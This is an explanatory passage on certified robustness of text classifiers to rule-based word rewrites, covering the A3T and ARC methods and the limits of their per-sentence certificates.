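A3T doesn't prove that the model it trains is robust, because its search can miss rewrites. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) later introduced ARC, which can prove robustness for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time. After each word, ARC calculates a range that contains every internal state the network could have reached through any permitted rewrite so far. Rewrites with the same opening words share calculations, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. If every state in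 the final range leads to the correct label, no permitted rewrite can change the prediction.

A sentence can fail to get a certificate even if the model handles all its rewrites correctly, because merging ranges can add values that no rewrite produces. For example, merging 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 gives 1 to 12, which adds the values between 2 and 10.

Each certificate covers one sentence, one trained model and one set of rules, with a limit on how many times each rule can be applied. Any other sentence needs its own check, and the certificate doesn't cover rewordings outside the rules. Zhang and colleagues tested A3T on small convolutional networks and built ARC for recurrent ones, so neither result applies directly to the transformers behind current language models.

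The certificates also rest on the assumption that every rewrite deserves the same label. One of the example rules in the 2020 paper deletes common words and turns "They are at school" into "They are school". Another rewrite changes "a dream cast" to "a dreaming casting". If a rule changes the meaning, the proof still holds, but the property it proves is undesirable. Rules mined for fact verification often wrongly replace "a" with "the", and a certificate against that replacement could prove that the model gives a true claim and a false one the same verdict.
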